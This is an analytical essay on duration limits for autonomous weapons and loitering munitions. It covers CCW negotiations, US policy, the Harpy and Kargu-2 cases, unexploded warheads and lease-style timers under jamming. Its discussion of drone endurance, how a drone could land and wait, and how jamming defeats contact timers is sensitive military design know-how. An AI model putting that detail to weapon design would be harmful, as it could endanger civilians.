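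Landmines and drones also differ in how long they can stay active. An untimed landmine can remain dangerous for decades, so a 30-day limit greatly shortens the danger. A drone with two hours of fuel will stop within two hours anyway, so a legal limit affects it only if the limit is shorter than that. A limit could matter more for a weapon that can land, wait and take off again, or one that lies on the seabed until a ship passes.

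The analogy with landmines is even weaker because drones move. A force can fence a minefield but not all the ground within a drone's range, so a time limit taken from the landmine rules also needs a geographical boundary.

A difference in sensors supports Lewis's preference for regulation. Unlike a pressure mine, a drone may carry software that can distinguish a tank from a bus. If the software does this reliably, a ban could prevent attacks that are more careful than those it leaves lawful. Its reliability in battle has to be tested, but the M85 bomblet's record in Lebanon is a reason to be wary of figures from test ranges.

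Supporters of a ban can cite the same history. Most states eventually decided that timers did not make anti-personnel mines acceptable, and banned the mines. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch want new rules to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. If states agreed, duration limits would apply mainly to weapons aimed at vehicles, ships and other objects, much as the CCW's remaining debate on mines has focused on anti-vehicle mines.

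### The time clause in American policy

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, already includes a rule on timing. The revised version, issued in January 2023, requires testing to show that a weapon completes its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with the intentions of its commander and operators. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before continuing. The original 2012 version included the timeframe but not the geographic area.

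The directive sets no maximum duration, so a ten-hour search is consistent with the clause if the commander intends the drone to search for ten hours. The clause guards against a weapon that keeps attacking for longer than its users intended, but it does not stop them from choosing too long a period.

The word "engagement" may narrow the clause as well. On a strict reading, an engagement begins when the weapon selects a target, so the clause might limit the final approach but not the hours of searching before it. A reading based on the rule's purpose would include the search, since that is when the surroundings change. Asking an operator also requires a working radio link.

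### "Duration" in the CCW drafts

The CCW experts similarly said in their 2023 report that states should, when necessary, limit the duration, geographical scope and scale of a weapon's operation. The phrase then went into the draft text they worked on for the next three years. *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, a briefing by the campaign group Article 36, counted these limits among the core elements of effective rules.

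Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, "including by" limiting the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements. A limit on duration is thus a way to keep the effects foreseeable, which matches the argument from the commander's forecast. The draft would also ban any use of an autonomous weapon if its user could not anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires. A week-long mission over a populated area might break that rule even if the weapon's timer worked.

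A separate clause said states should ensure that the weapon can be deactivated "in a timely manner and/or" that it has a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization. Because of the "and/or", a state could rely on a recall signal alone or an automatic mechanism alone. Unlike the landmine protocol's rules for scattered anti-personnel mines, the December draft required no back-up and set no failure rates. It also did not define the mechanisms.

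The chair had a newer draft when the experts met again in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the meeting, urged governments to keep the draft's limits on time and space and its requirement that users be able to deactivate or neutralize the weapon. The wording was still open, and the paragraph on these measures was renumbered several times that week as the chair revised the text.

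### What governments wanted in September 2026

Most of the argument was about whether the measures were duties or suggestions. The ICRC considered all of them necessary, though their details would vary from case to case. Its delegate pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or time, so the measures were already very flexible. Bangladesh's delegate objected that expressions such as "can limit" would turn essential safeguards into options. Sri Lanka wanted mandatory minimum standards, and Pakistan did not want states to treat the measures as a menu.

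Israel proposed wording that the measures "can include, where appropriate" the listed items. Finland also read the list as examples. Australia said it could not support wording that required the measures in all circumstances, and Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. The United Arab Emirates supported limits on duration as long as nobody treated them as a fixed set of criteria for every operation.

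The United States held that the existing rules on attacks always require measures to limit civilian harm, and its proposed text gave restrictions on duration as an example. But it objected to requiring deactivation "in a timely manner", arguing that humanitarian law does not "abstractly impose time limits" on weapons. It proposed instead that forces should, to the extent feasible, neutralize or deactivate a weapon when it "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated".

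The American delegate took this formula from the landmine protocol's rule on scattered anti-vehicle mines, which sets no numerical limit. The United States used the history of mines to loosen the clause on deactivation, while Ukraine used it to defend the draft.

The American formula doesn't fit the argument from the commander's forecast, because a military purpose can outlast a forecast. Suppose an army wants to close a road for three days. After three hours, the commander may no longer know whether soldiers or refugees are using it. The American wording would still allow a weapon to stay active for the full three days, unless another rule required it to stop sooner.

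Ireland and others raised a concern that a long time might pass between human judgement and the weapon's effects. The United States responded with another measure, under which forces would, where feasible, monitor the weapon and redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement. This would help when a crew can still reach the weapon. A time limit is most useful when the crew cannot, because intervention may then not be "feasible".

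### What the experts adopted, and what remains open

The experts finished in the early hours of 5 September, having stopped the clock so that the report could be dated 4 September. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and reports that the United States sought more flexibility on human judgement. Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign Stop Killer Robots told Reuters that in the last hours governments had substantially diluted three years' work.

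Human Rights Watch lists the main references dropped from the final version: design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The omission of predictability bears directly on time limits, because a commander cannot make a useful forecast for an unpredictable weapon.

The limits on duration are not on that list. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to a preparatory meeting the following week. He said it specifies how people exercise control and judgement and includes "relevant measures". Some reference to duration therefore probably survived in paragraph 36, where the measures of control ended up. But neither account quotes it, so the December 2025 wording is evidence of what governments were considering,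 not of what they adopted.

Governments disagree about the text's legal effect, whatever its exact wording. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said shortly before the adoption that the text created no new legal obligations, did not require constant human control, and should not be read as requiring states to share source code. It also said that the word "must" referred only to obligations that each state already had. On that interpretation, a time limit is required only where existing law requires one.

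The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open formal negotiations on a binding instrument. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press, citing Reuters) reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a relatively short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control.

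The conference compromised by agreeing to "develop" an instrument, because some delegations would not accept a mandate to "negotiate" one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts now have two years to develop it and recommend its legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported. The ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

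The new talks could still produce a binding limit on duration, a voluntary one, or none. Because the CCW works by consensus, any one of its 128 parties can block a limit, as a few objectors did in 2006 with a proposed limit on the active life of anti-vehicle mines.

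## Loitering munitions: flight time, mission time and what is left afterwards

A rule that limits the "duration" of a loitering munition could refer to how long the drone can fly, how long its crew sets it to search, or how long its warhead stays dangerous. The flight ends when the fuel or battery runs out, though a programmed setting or an operator's order can end the search sooner. In either case, the warhead may still be dangerous afterwards because the explosive remains.

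Suppose a drone has fuel for nine hours, cruises at 150 kilometres an hour and has to search an area 200 kilometres away. The journey takes 80 minutes, which leaves up to seven hours and 40 minutes for the search. If the commander limits the search to one hour, the drone will still have more than six hours of fuel afterwards, so its designers must plan where it goes next. If it comes down in a field without exploding, its warhead may still be there when a farmer ploughs the following spring.

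### The Harpy and its relatives

Some missiles could search for targets before loitering munitions became common. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that could fly a search pattern over the area where the launching crew expected to find a ship. Britain's ALARM missile, which the Royal Air Force used in the 1991 Gulf War, attacked radars. If a radar switched off, the missile could hang from a parachute and wait for it to transmit again. These missiles could search only briefly, while a slow aircraft with a small engine can search for hours.

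The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) began developing in the 1980s, is the clearest example of an autonomous loitering munition. Its crew launches it from a canister on a truck and programs it to fly to a search area, where it circles and scans for radar signals on frequencies the crew specified. When it detects a match, it can dive on the transmitter without anyone approving the strike. The crew chooses the area and the kind of radar, but not the individual radar. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a brochure for the weapon, calls it "fully autonomous and independent".

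The Harpy brochure mentions "extended loitering capability" but does not say how many hours. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists nine hours of flight and a range of 200 kilometres, citing IAI for both. Palladyne AI, a vendor of the weapon, also gives nine hours and says that the Harpy can fly missions of that length without satellite navigation. The 200-kilometre limit appears to come from the radio link rather than the fuel, since a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour would cover 1,350 kilometres in nine hours. If so, a Harpy could fly far beyond the point where its crew could contact it.

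If the target radar switches off, the Harpy breaks off its attack and goes back to circling and searching. It can attack any matching signal until its fuel runs out. Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, a similar weapon, reportedly does the same. Its developers say it can loiter for more than 500 kilometres in case a lost signal returns. Its published range of 1,000 kilometres and flight time of five hours imply a speed of about 200 kilometres an hour, so it could wait for roughly two and a half hours.

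According to Watts and Bode, the crew of the newer Harpy NG can program it to attack a secondary target or ditch in a designated area if it cannot find its intended target. Ditching ends the search without a strike, but attacking a secondary target may endanger different people. The risk to civilians could therefore differ greatly between two missions with the same time limit.

### Long flights with an operator in control

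IAI's Harop resembles the Harpy but carries a camera. It flies by itself to a holding area, where an operator takes over, studies the video and selects a target. The operator can call off the dive and try again with the same drone. IAI gives a flight time of nine hours, while an older report by FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, gives six. The same report lists a 23-kilogram warhead.

The camera lets the Harop attack things that emit no radar signal. In 2016 a spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry said that an Azerbaijani Harop had hit a bus carrying Armenian military volunteers and killed seven people. An operator can look at a bus before attacking it, but the Harpy's radar seeker would not have responded to the bus. Having a human decide therefore does not always narrow the range of possible targets.

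The American Switchblade 300 and the Russian Lancet-3 are much smaller and are also designed to rely on an operator. A soldier can carry a Switchblade in its launch tube. The operator marks a target on a screen, and the drone's software tracks it even if it moves.

The table compares these weapons and two others. Its figures come from manufacturers and press reports, not from measurements in combat.

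| Weapon | Flight time | What selects the target | Known end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 9 hours | The drone, by radar signal | Dives on the radar; otherwise unclear |
| Chien Hsiang | 5 hours | The drone, by radar signal | Dives on the radar; otherwise unclear |
| Harop | 6 or 9 hours | The operator, by video | Dives on the target; otherwise unclear |
| Switchblade 300 | About 15 minutes | The operator, by video | Dives on the target; otherwise unclear |
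| Lancet-3 | About 40 minutes | The operator, by video | Dives on the target; otherwise unclear |
| Kargu-2 | 30 minutes | The operator, according to its maker; disputed | Strikes the target; otherwise unclear |

The last column is the least satisfactory, because a dive is the end state only when the mission succeeds. Some loitering munitions can also land for recovery. The danger to people under the flight path depends heavily on whether a drone that fails its mission returns, explodes in the air or falls with its warhead intact.

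A drone with an operator may fly for hours but act alone only in its final dive. At 100 kilometres an hour, it covers the last two kilometres in 72 seconds and the last 500 metres in 18. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon does not cover the drone even during the dive, because a person has already chosen the target. A limit on autonomous operation would therefore hardly affect a Harop in its normal mode, even though it can stay in the air for most of a day.

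A single drone can also have both autonomous and operator-controlled modes. IAI's Mini Harpy, unveiled in 2019, can loiter for up to two hours. According to Watts and Bode, it can attack radars autonomously, and an operator can use its camera to select targets that do not transmit. Shephard Media's *IAI launches Mini Harpy loitering munition* (2019) reported the company's statement that operators could stop an attack at any stage. A limit on autonomous operation would have to apply only to the autonomous mode, so somebody would need to know which mode the crew had selected.

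### What Bode and Watts found

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) is the fullest public study of human control over these weapons. It examined 24 loitering munitions from companies in ten states, including eight from Israel and four from the United States. At least 16 states had acquired one or more of them. Three mainly target radars, eight target armoured vehicles and 13 target people and unarmoured vehicles.

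The researchers gathered manufacturers' brochures, defence ministry statements, news reports, earlier databases and social media posts. For each weapon they recorded the flight time, range, sensors, warhead, target types and the tasks its manufacturer said were automatic. They also studied how armed forces had used such weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

All 24 weapons appeared to have some automatic navigation. Manufacturers or other sources described at least eight as having software that recognizes targets or objects. Companies presented most of the 24 as needing a person's approval to strike, and a majority had a means of calling off an attack. Even so, Bode and Watts concluded that many had a "latent" ability to find and strike targets without further human intervention.

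They chose the 24 to include weapons from leading manufacturers, newer manufacturers and recent wars. The sample is not random, so eight out of 24 is not an estimate of how common target recognition is worldwide. They left out Iran's Shahed-136, partly because it may not count as a loitering munition. Analysts say that it flies to fixed coordinates and cannot hit moving targets.

Brochures are weak evidence of what a weapon can do. Bode and Watts warn that companies may exaggerate autonomy to attract buyers and play it down before the United Nations. Bode and Watts had not seen the weapons tested and could not tell whether armed forces used the autonomous functions. This uncertainty also applies to the Harpy, which can operate autonomously but later gained a radio link that lets an operator designate targets.

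Bode and Watts argue that a person's approval may become "more nominal than meaningful". An operator under fire may trust the software too readily or have too little time to question it. WB Group, the Polish maker of the Warmate, says that one person can control ten of its drones at once. If the operator divided an hour's flight equally, each drone would get six minutes of attention. Bode and Watts's concern is sensible, but it draws largely on research into other automated systems. Nor can a brochure that lists an abort command show how often tired operators use it.

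Bode and Watts also treat a drone's range as the radius within which it might strike. For the anti-personnel and anti-armour weapons, flight times ran from 15 minutes to six hours and ranges from five to 50 kilometres. The crew may confine a drone to a much smaller area than its range allows. Bode and Watts recommend binding controls on both duration and area, and a ban on autonomous attacks on people. They published the study in collaboration with Article 36, which campaigns for such rules.

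### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021 a panel of UN experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya appeared to describe the first autonomous drone attack on soldiers. One paragraph of its 548-page report (UN Security Council, 2021) drew worldwide attention. It concerned fighting in March 2020, when forces allied with the government in Tripoli drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar.

The paragraph, which the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces in full, says drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating troops. It names the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, as one of the "lethal autonomous weapons systems", which it says "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

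This wording does not establish that a Kargu-2 selected and attacked anyone by itself. The sentence about the hunt attributes it to "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or" the autonomous weapons, so a remotely piloted aircraft could have carried out any particular strike. The paragraph also does not identify anyone a Kargu-2 killed or injured.

The phrase about data connectivity is ambiguous too. It could describe a drone that flies without a radio link to coordinates a person has entered and explodes there, in which case a person would have chosen the place. In a 2018 video, the manufacturer, STM, advertised this function as the ability to "autonomously fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates". The same video appeared to show the drone identifying a parked pick-up truck, which suggests that it could do more than follow coordinates.

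STM denied that the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya. Its chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said that the drone could not select and attack a target "unless an operator pushes the button". He also said that the drone's software could tell people, animals and vehicles apart. These statements are compatible, because software can classify an object while a person decides whether to attack it. However, STM had a commercial reason to deny the allegation, and it had earlier advertised both autonomous and manual modes.

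After the UN report, the company stopped calling the Kargu-2 an autonomous attack drone and emphasized the operator's role. Bode and Watts think the company probably changed its description more than it changed the drone. They conclude that the Kargu-2 may have been capable of attacking autonomously, but that nobody has established whether it did in Libya.

According to its list of embargo violations, the panel identified the transfer of the Kargu-2 to Libya on 27 May 2020, about two months after the fighting. The drone could still have been there in March, but the list does not show what mode any operator used. Investigators would need something like the drone's stored settings or the operator's recordings to establish that. Wreckage can identify the model, but a photograph of it will not show whether a person approved the strike.

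If the allegation is true, each drone could have searched for at most half an hour before its battery ran out. That limit would have done little to protect soldiers retreating along a road within range.

### Target recognition since Libya

Claims of autonomous attacks have also come from Ukraine. In October 2022 Lieutenant Colonel Yaroslav Honchar said that his country "already conducts fully robotic operations, without human intervention". That phrase could describe a drone that selects its own target or one that flies to programmed coordinates. An official at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, said around the same time that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". Neither statement documents a particular attack.

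Both sides in Ukraine have since used drones whose software can complete an attack after the pilot loses the video link, often because of jamming. Usually, the pilot finds and chooses the target, then locks the software onto it. The software recognizes the target well enough to follow it, and the drone flies the last few hundred metres alone, which takes seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. If the drone arrives without a lock and has to search, it might act alone for several minutes, and nobody could correct it if it mistook an ambulance for a target.

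The two arrangements can look identical to a witness who sees only the impact. Video showing a box around a vehicle does not establish which one was used, since a pilot or the software may have put the box there. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from the Canadian institute CIGI, says that armed forces already use some loitering munitions with software that helps recognize targets. It adds that people usually approve the strikes, although some of the weapons appear able to attack without approval.

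Manufacturers' claims have become broader. IAI's brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises "automatic search and engagement of both stationary and moving targets of all types", which on its face goes beyond homing on radars. IAI's product page for the same drone lists both a fully autonomous mode and one with a person in control. The brochure is good evidence that IAI sees a market for automatic attacks on many kinds of target, but it is not evidence that an army has carried one out.

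### When the drone comes down

A loitering munition that crashes without exploding leaves behind a warhead, and often a damaged battery or some fuel. The Kargu-2's warhead weighs up to 1.3 kilograms and the Lancet-3's up to 3 kilograms. The Harop's weighs 23 kilograms, more than 75 times as much as a complete M85 bomblet. Bomblets the size of the M85 killed people in Lebanon months after the war. An unexploded Harop is easier to see than a bomblet, but it could do far more damage.

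The risk that a fallen warhead will explode depends partly on when it armed. If the warhead arms only in the final dive, a drone that runs out of fuel while searching should fall with its warhead unarmed. A drone that armed, dived and failed to explode is probably more dangerous. A clearance team may not know which of the two it has found. Tests on Norwegian bomblets also showed that even unarmed duds could explode when handled roughly.

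A single find may reveal little, as an example from Libya shows. In April 2020 a photograph of a Warmate appeared on social media, and WB Group confirmed that it showed the dismantled body of one of its drones. A Polish defence magazine thought the drone was probably damaged before use. The UN panel recorded the Warmate but could not identify its supplier or user. The photograph is therefore evidence that the weapon reached Libya, but not that it failed in an attack.

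A failure rate requires a count of launches as well as duds. In Lebanon, King and colleagues could use the debris of the carrier shells to work out how many M85 bomblets had fallen on a site. Drones arrive separately, and those that fail may lie anywhere along their routes. Investigators could count the remains of exploded and unexploded drones, but they would probably miss one that went down in a forest. The best figures would come from launch records, which only the force that launched the drones holds.

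Watts and Bode's catalogue has headings for flight time, warhead and autonomous functions, but none for the share of warheads that fail to explode. A buyer could use it to compare how long each drone can threaten a target, but not how likely it is to leave an unexploded warhead behind.

The law on explosive remnants does not clearly cover every unexploded loitering munition. The CCW's Protocol V describes unexploded ordnance as munitions that should have exploded but failed to. That clearly includes a drone that hits a tank without exploding. A drone that found no target and ditched as its crew had programmed did not fail in that sense, although its warhead is still in the ground. A government could reasonably read the protocol to cover both, since its purpose is to protect people from explosives after a war, but clearer wording would prevent disputes.

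### Does a small battery do the work of a time limit?

For the smallest drones, battery life provides much of the protection that supporters of duration limits want. A commander cannot make a Switchblade 300 search for three hours. The battery's limit needs no clock or radio link, and it works even if the software fails.

A battery sets the same maximum flight time everywhere, but the commander's forecast of who will be in the area may become unreliable long before the battery runs out. If civilian vehicles enter an area at random, on average once an hour, the chance that at least one will arrive is 22% during a 15-minute flight, 49% during a 40-minute flight and more than 99.9% during a nine-hour flight.

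Flight time also reflects what the military customer wants, and engineers try to increase it. IAI gave the Harpy NG a longer flight time than the original Harpy. A drone that flies for 40 minutes today may have a successor that flies for two hours, and no government would need to change a rule or announce anything, whereas a legal limit would stay the same until governments changed it.

Using many drones can also cancel the benefit of a short flight. STM has described tests of up to 20 Kargu-2s operating together. If each flies for half an hour, they total ten drone-hours, more than a single Harpy flight. Launching small drones from aircraft can also extend their reach. The American company Kratos has launched a Switchblade from a larger drone, which carries it towards the target. The Switchblade still flies for only minutes, but it can now do so much farther from the soldiers who sent it.

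Searching until the battery runs out is also a poor way to end a flight, because the drone may fall on whatever is below. A timer could end the search while the drone still has enough power to return or reach a ditching area, so a time limit can be useful even when it is only a few minutes shorter than the maximum flight time.

Limited endurance does little to protect civilians from a weapon like the Harpy, which can fly for nine hours. In that time, a city's traffic can build up in the morning, clear and build up again. The main protection for civilians is that the Harpy attacks only radars.

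### Drones that land and wait

Flying uses far more power than watching, so a drone that can land could stay active much longer. Suppose a small quadcopter has a 100-watt-hour battery and uses 200 watts in the air, which lets it fly for half an hour. If it lands, uses half the battery's capacity while waiting and saves enough for take-off, it could run a camera and computer that use five watts for ten hours. If a simple sensor that uses a tenth of a watt kept watch and woke the camera only when something approached, the wait could last up to 500 hours, or about three weeks. A small solar panel might extend that indefinitely in good weather.

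A limit on flying time would miss most of the danger, because this drone would spend less than half an hour in the air and three weeks ready to attack. A duration limit would have to count the whole period in which the weapon could respond to a target, including time on the ground with its motors off. A short period in sleep mode should not restart the count.

If such a drone exploded where it sat when somebody came near, it could arguably meet the CCW protocol's definition of a mine, which covers munitions on or near the ground that are set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. A version that targeted people might then have to meet the 30-day and 120-day limits, while one that targeted vehicles would face only the weaker rules for anti-vehicle mines. A drone that took off and chased its target would be harder to classify.

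Such a drone would also be harder to contain than a mine, because it could attack someone several kilometres outside any fence. Deminers in Kuwait had to find mines that stayed in place, but a live drone could move into a field hours after deminers had searched it and declared it safe.

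## Enforcing a time limit when communications are lost

A timer, unlike recall or live supervision, still works after the crew loses contact with the weapon, because the weapon carries both the clock and the mechanism that ends its active life.

Some other limits work without a link, but they serve different purposes. A cap on attacks or a list of permitted targets does not end a search that has found nothing. A geographical boundary works only if the drone can determine its position, and an enemy that jams the radio link may jam satellite navigation too. The drone could then attack outside its boundary while its software still records its position as inside.

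In Ukraine, jamming has made losing the link a normal part of drone warfare. Pilots often lose the video feed near the end of an attack, when the drone is low and close to enemy jammers. Both sides now use software that can finish an attack without the pilot, as well as drones that trail a fibre-optic cable instead of relying on radio. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security outlet, argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because the American military is preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

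### Three clocks on one flight

Suppose a drone searches for targets on its own while an operator watches and can call it back. It has a launch timer of 120 minutes, and the link fails permanently at minute 40. The table compares the launch timer alone with two kinds of contact timer, one of which copies the 1907 rule for drifting mines.

| Rule | Search ends | Time without supervision | Distance flown in that time at 100 km/h |
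|---|---|---|---|
| Launch timer only | Minute 120 | 80 minutes | 133 km |
| One hour after loss of control, as in 1907 | Minute 100 | 60 minutes | 100 km |
| Ten-minute contact timer | Minute 50 | 10 minutes | 17 km |

If a drone has one timer that starts at launch and another that starts when contact breaks, its search ends when either timer runs out. The launch timer matters most when contact breaks late. Suppose the launch timer is set to 120 minutes and the contact timer to 60, as under the 1907 rule. If the link failed at minute 110, the contact timer alone would let the drone search until minute 170, but the launch timer would stop it at minute 120.

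An intermittent link can defeat the purpose of a contact timer. Suppose that after minute 40 the link repeatedly fails for nine minutes and returns for one. A ten-minute contact timer never runs out, even though the operator is out of contact for 72 of the remaining 80 minutes. A 20-minute limit on the total time out of contact would end the search at minute 62.

### What counts as control

If the drone cannot receive orders after launch, its operator never had control in the sense of the 1907 rule, even with perfect video. The one-hour limit then starts at launch, and the search has to end at minute 60 rather than minute 100.

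A link can also fail in only one direction. If the video fails but the drone still receives orders, the operator has control in the narrow sense of being able to stop an attack, but cannot see whom the drone is about to hit. A contact timer meant to protect civilians should start when either direction fails, because the operator has to see a mistake to stop it.

The timer also needs a test of whether an operator is still supervising the drone. Radio links commonly exchange automatic signals to confirm that the connection works, but a ground station could keep sending them after its crew had fled or died, so they don't show that anyone is present. Some trains brake automatically unless the driver regularly presses a pedal or button, and a drone's timer could similarly require the operator to confirm that the search should continue. This is a better test, although an operator in charge of ten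 drones may confirm without checking each one.

### A permission that lapses unless someone renews it

Computer scientists faced a similar problem with files on a network. A workstation runs faster if it keeps its own copy of a file, but the copy goes out of date when someone changes the original on the central server. If the connection is lost, the server cannot notify the workstation of the change.

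*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed a permission with a time limit. While a workstation holds a lease on a file, the server won't let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval. In the paper's example, a workstation gets a ten-second lease on a program. Five seconds later it can still run its copy without checking with the server, but after ten seconds it has to check first. If someone wants to install a new version and the workstation is unreachable, the server waits until the lease runs out and then installs it.

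A crew could give a drone permission to attack for ten minutes and renew it as long as the search seemed justified. If the link failed, the renewals would stop arriving and the permission would lapse. The crew could tell from its own clock when this had happened, without hearing from the drone.

This would be useful if, for example, the two sides agreed to a ceasefire at minute 60. With a ten-minute lease, the commander could say the drone should have stopped attacking at about minute 50. If the drone had only a launch timer, the commander would have to warn everyone that it might attack until minute 120.

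A drone that depends on a recall order has the same weakness as the Andrew file system, one of the older systems that Gray and Cheriton discuss. Andrew gave workstations permission to use their copies of files with no time limit and relied on the server to notify them of changes. A workstation that missed a notice might go on using an out-of-date file, so workstations checked with the server every ten minutes to limit the damage. Jamming can likewise block a recall order and leave a drone attacking. If the drone needs a lease, which expires unless the crew renews it, blocking the crew's messages ends the attack when the lease runs out.

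In an early version of the Andrew file system, workstations checked with the server every time they opened a file, and the load became excessive as the system grew. Requiring a person to approve every strike puts a similar burden on the operator. In Gray and Cheriton's analysis of another system, a ten-second lease cut the checking traffic to a tenth of its level without leases. That figure depends on how often people open files, so it doesn't apply to drones. But a drone with a lease needs only one short renewal per period, however many vehicles it examines.

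The crew has to count from the last renewal it sent. Suppose the drone's video fails at minute 40, but the crew keeps sending renewals until minute 43. The drone may have received the last one, so its permission could run until minute 53. Gray and Cheriton's server has a similar problem after a crash, because it may have lost its record of the leases it granted. It can wait for the longest term it has granted before it allows any changes. A command post that has lost its records could do the same.

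The drone's permission should also end slightly before the crew believes it has ended. Gray and Cheriton's formula for the usable term is:

usable term = term granted − message delay − allowance for clock error

If the result is negative, the usable term is zero. With a ten-minute lease, a delay of up to 20 seconds and a one-second allowance, the drone should stop 579 seconds after it receives a renewal. It should not start a dive that it cannot finish in that time. If it can start one, the crew has to add the length of the dive before treating the area as safe.

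Leases do not limit the total length of a mission, because a crew can keep renewing them until the fuel runs out. A timer that starts at launch can set that limit, provided the crew cannot extend it remotely.

### How wrong can the clock be?

Gray and Cheriton's method requires clocks whose error stays within a known bound. If the drone's clock runs slow, or the crew's runs fast, the crew may believe the permission has ended while the drone is still attacking. The opposite errors are safe for bystanders and only shorten the mission.

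Clock drift is a very small problem in practice. A clock with an error of 50 parts per million gains or loses 0.18 seconds an hour (3,600 × 0.00005), or 0.36 seconds in two hours. Over the 30 days that the CCW protocol allows a scattered mine, the error would be a little over two minutes. Even if extreme cold made the drone's clock ten times worse, the error over a two-hour flight would be less than four seconds.

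Power loss, resets and false time signals can cause much larger errors. If the drone's electronics restart at minute 90 and the timer starts again from zero, a 120-minute limit expires at minute 210, fuel permitting. If the drone takes the time from satellites and accepts a signal that is an hour slow, the limit expires an hour late.

Designers can reduce these risks by measuring elapsed time with an internal clock and storing the count in memory that survives a loss of power. They can also make the drone treat any gap in the count as expiry, although a harmless restart would end the mission. Letting the drone attack only while it holds a valid permission is safer still than relying on a timer to switch it off. If the clock fails, the attack ends, much as a mine is disabled when its battery dies.

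Gray and Cheriton's guarantee doesn't cover "Byzantine" failures, in which part of the system behaves arbitrarily, such as by sending false messages. An enemy may cause this kind of failure, so the drone must check that each renewal comes from its crew. Forged renewals are probably less dangerous than blocked ones, because an enemy has little reason to prolong an attack on its own forces.

The method also assumes that the drone complies with its lease. The crew can calculate when the drone's permission should have ended, but they can't tell whether the mechanism worked. The mines in Kuwait and the bomblets in Lebanon are good reasons not to assume that it did.

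### The jamming dilemma

A contact timer ends a drone's mission after a set time without communication. A short timer lets a jammer end the mission, while a long one leaves the drone unsupervised for longer. A very short timer would also end many flights because of accidental interference.

Suppose interference breaks the link six times during a flight, and the lengths of the breaks follow an exponential distribution with a mean of two minutes, so long breaks are rarer than short ones. The chance that at least one break outlasts a contact timer of *C* minutes is 1 − (1 − e^(−*C*/2))^6.

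| Contact timer | Chance that interference ends the flight | Longest distance flown in one break at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | More than 99% | 1.7 km |
| 5 minutes | 40% | 8 km |
| 10 minutes | 4% | 17 km |
| 30 minutes | Almost zero | 50 km |

On these assumptions, ten minutes is a reasonable compromise, and a longer timer gains little. But an enemy can keep a jammer running for much longer than ordinary interference lasts. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour straight through the middle of a jammed circle 30 kilometres across is out of contact for 18 minutes, so a ten-minute timer ends the mission inside the circle. A 20-minute timer lets the drone through, but the enemy can respond by adding a second jammer.

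Jamming also changes how much of a campaign goes unsupervised. Suppose it cuts the link at minute 40 on half of all flights, and the other half last the full 120 minutes with the link intact. With only a launch timer, drones spend a third of their flying time without supervision. With a ten-minute contact timer, the share is about 6%.

A short timer mostly burdens the force that launches the drones, which loses missions and has to send replacements, while a long timer mostly endangers people on the ground. A force that sets its own timer will therefore tend to choose a longer one than those people would want, which is an argument for an outside rule.

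No single time limit would suit every mission. In Gray and Cheriton's lease system, the server can choose a different term for each file, including zero for a file that many users often change. A commander could similarly require approval for every strike over a busy road and allow a longer lease for a search for radars at sea. A fibre-optic cable makes the choice easier because an enemy cannot jam it from a distance. The cable can still break, but a short contact timer would end far fewer missions than it would over radio.

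A defender of long timers could argue that some attacks are lawful without supervision, so losing the link should not have to end them. This is a good argument if the commander assessed the whole flight before launch on the assumption that no one would supervise it. It is much weaker if the commander approved a two-hour search in a busy area only because an operator would be watching, since losing the link then removes one of the reasons for the approval.

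### What should happen when the link fails?

A radio-controlled crane can stop when it loses the operator's signal, because a stationary crane is usually safe. A drone in the air has no equally safe state. Designers have to choose what it does next, and the main choices are:

| Default | What the drone does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Ends the search and lands, ditches or destroys itself | May endanger people below or leave a live warhead |
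| Return | Flies back to its crew or a recovery point | Needs navigation and enough fuel |
| Attack only targets already chosen | Completes an attack that a person approved | The target or its surroundings may have changed |
| Continue | Goes on selecting and attacking targets | Nobody can correct a mistake |

Many civilian drones return to their take-off point or land when they lose the controller's signal. Large military drones typically fly a preprogrammed route, which gives the crew time to restore the link or brings the aircraft home. These practices suit aircraft that their owners want back, but many loitering munitions cannot land safely, and soldiers may not want an armed drone flying back towards them.

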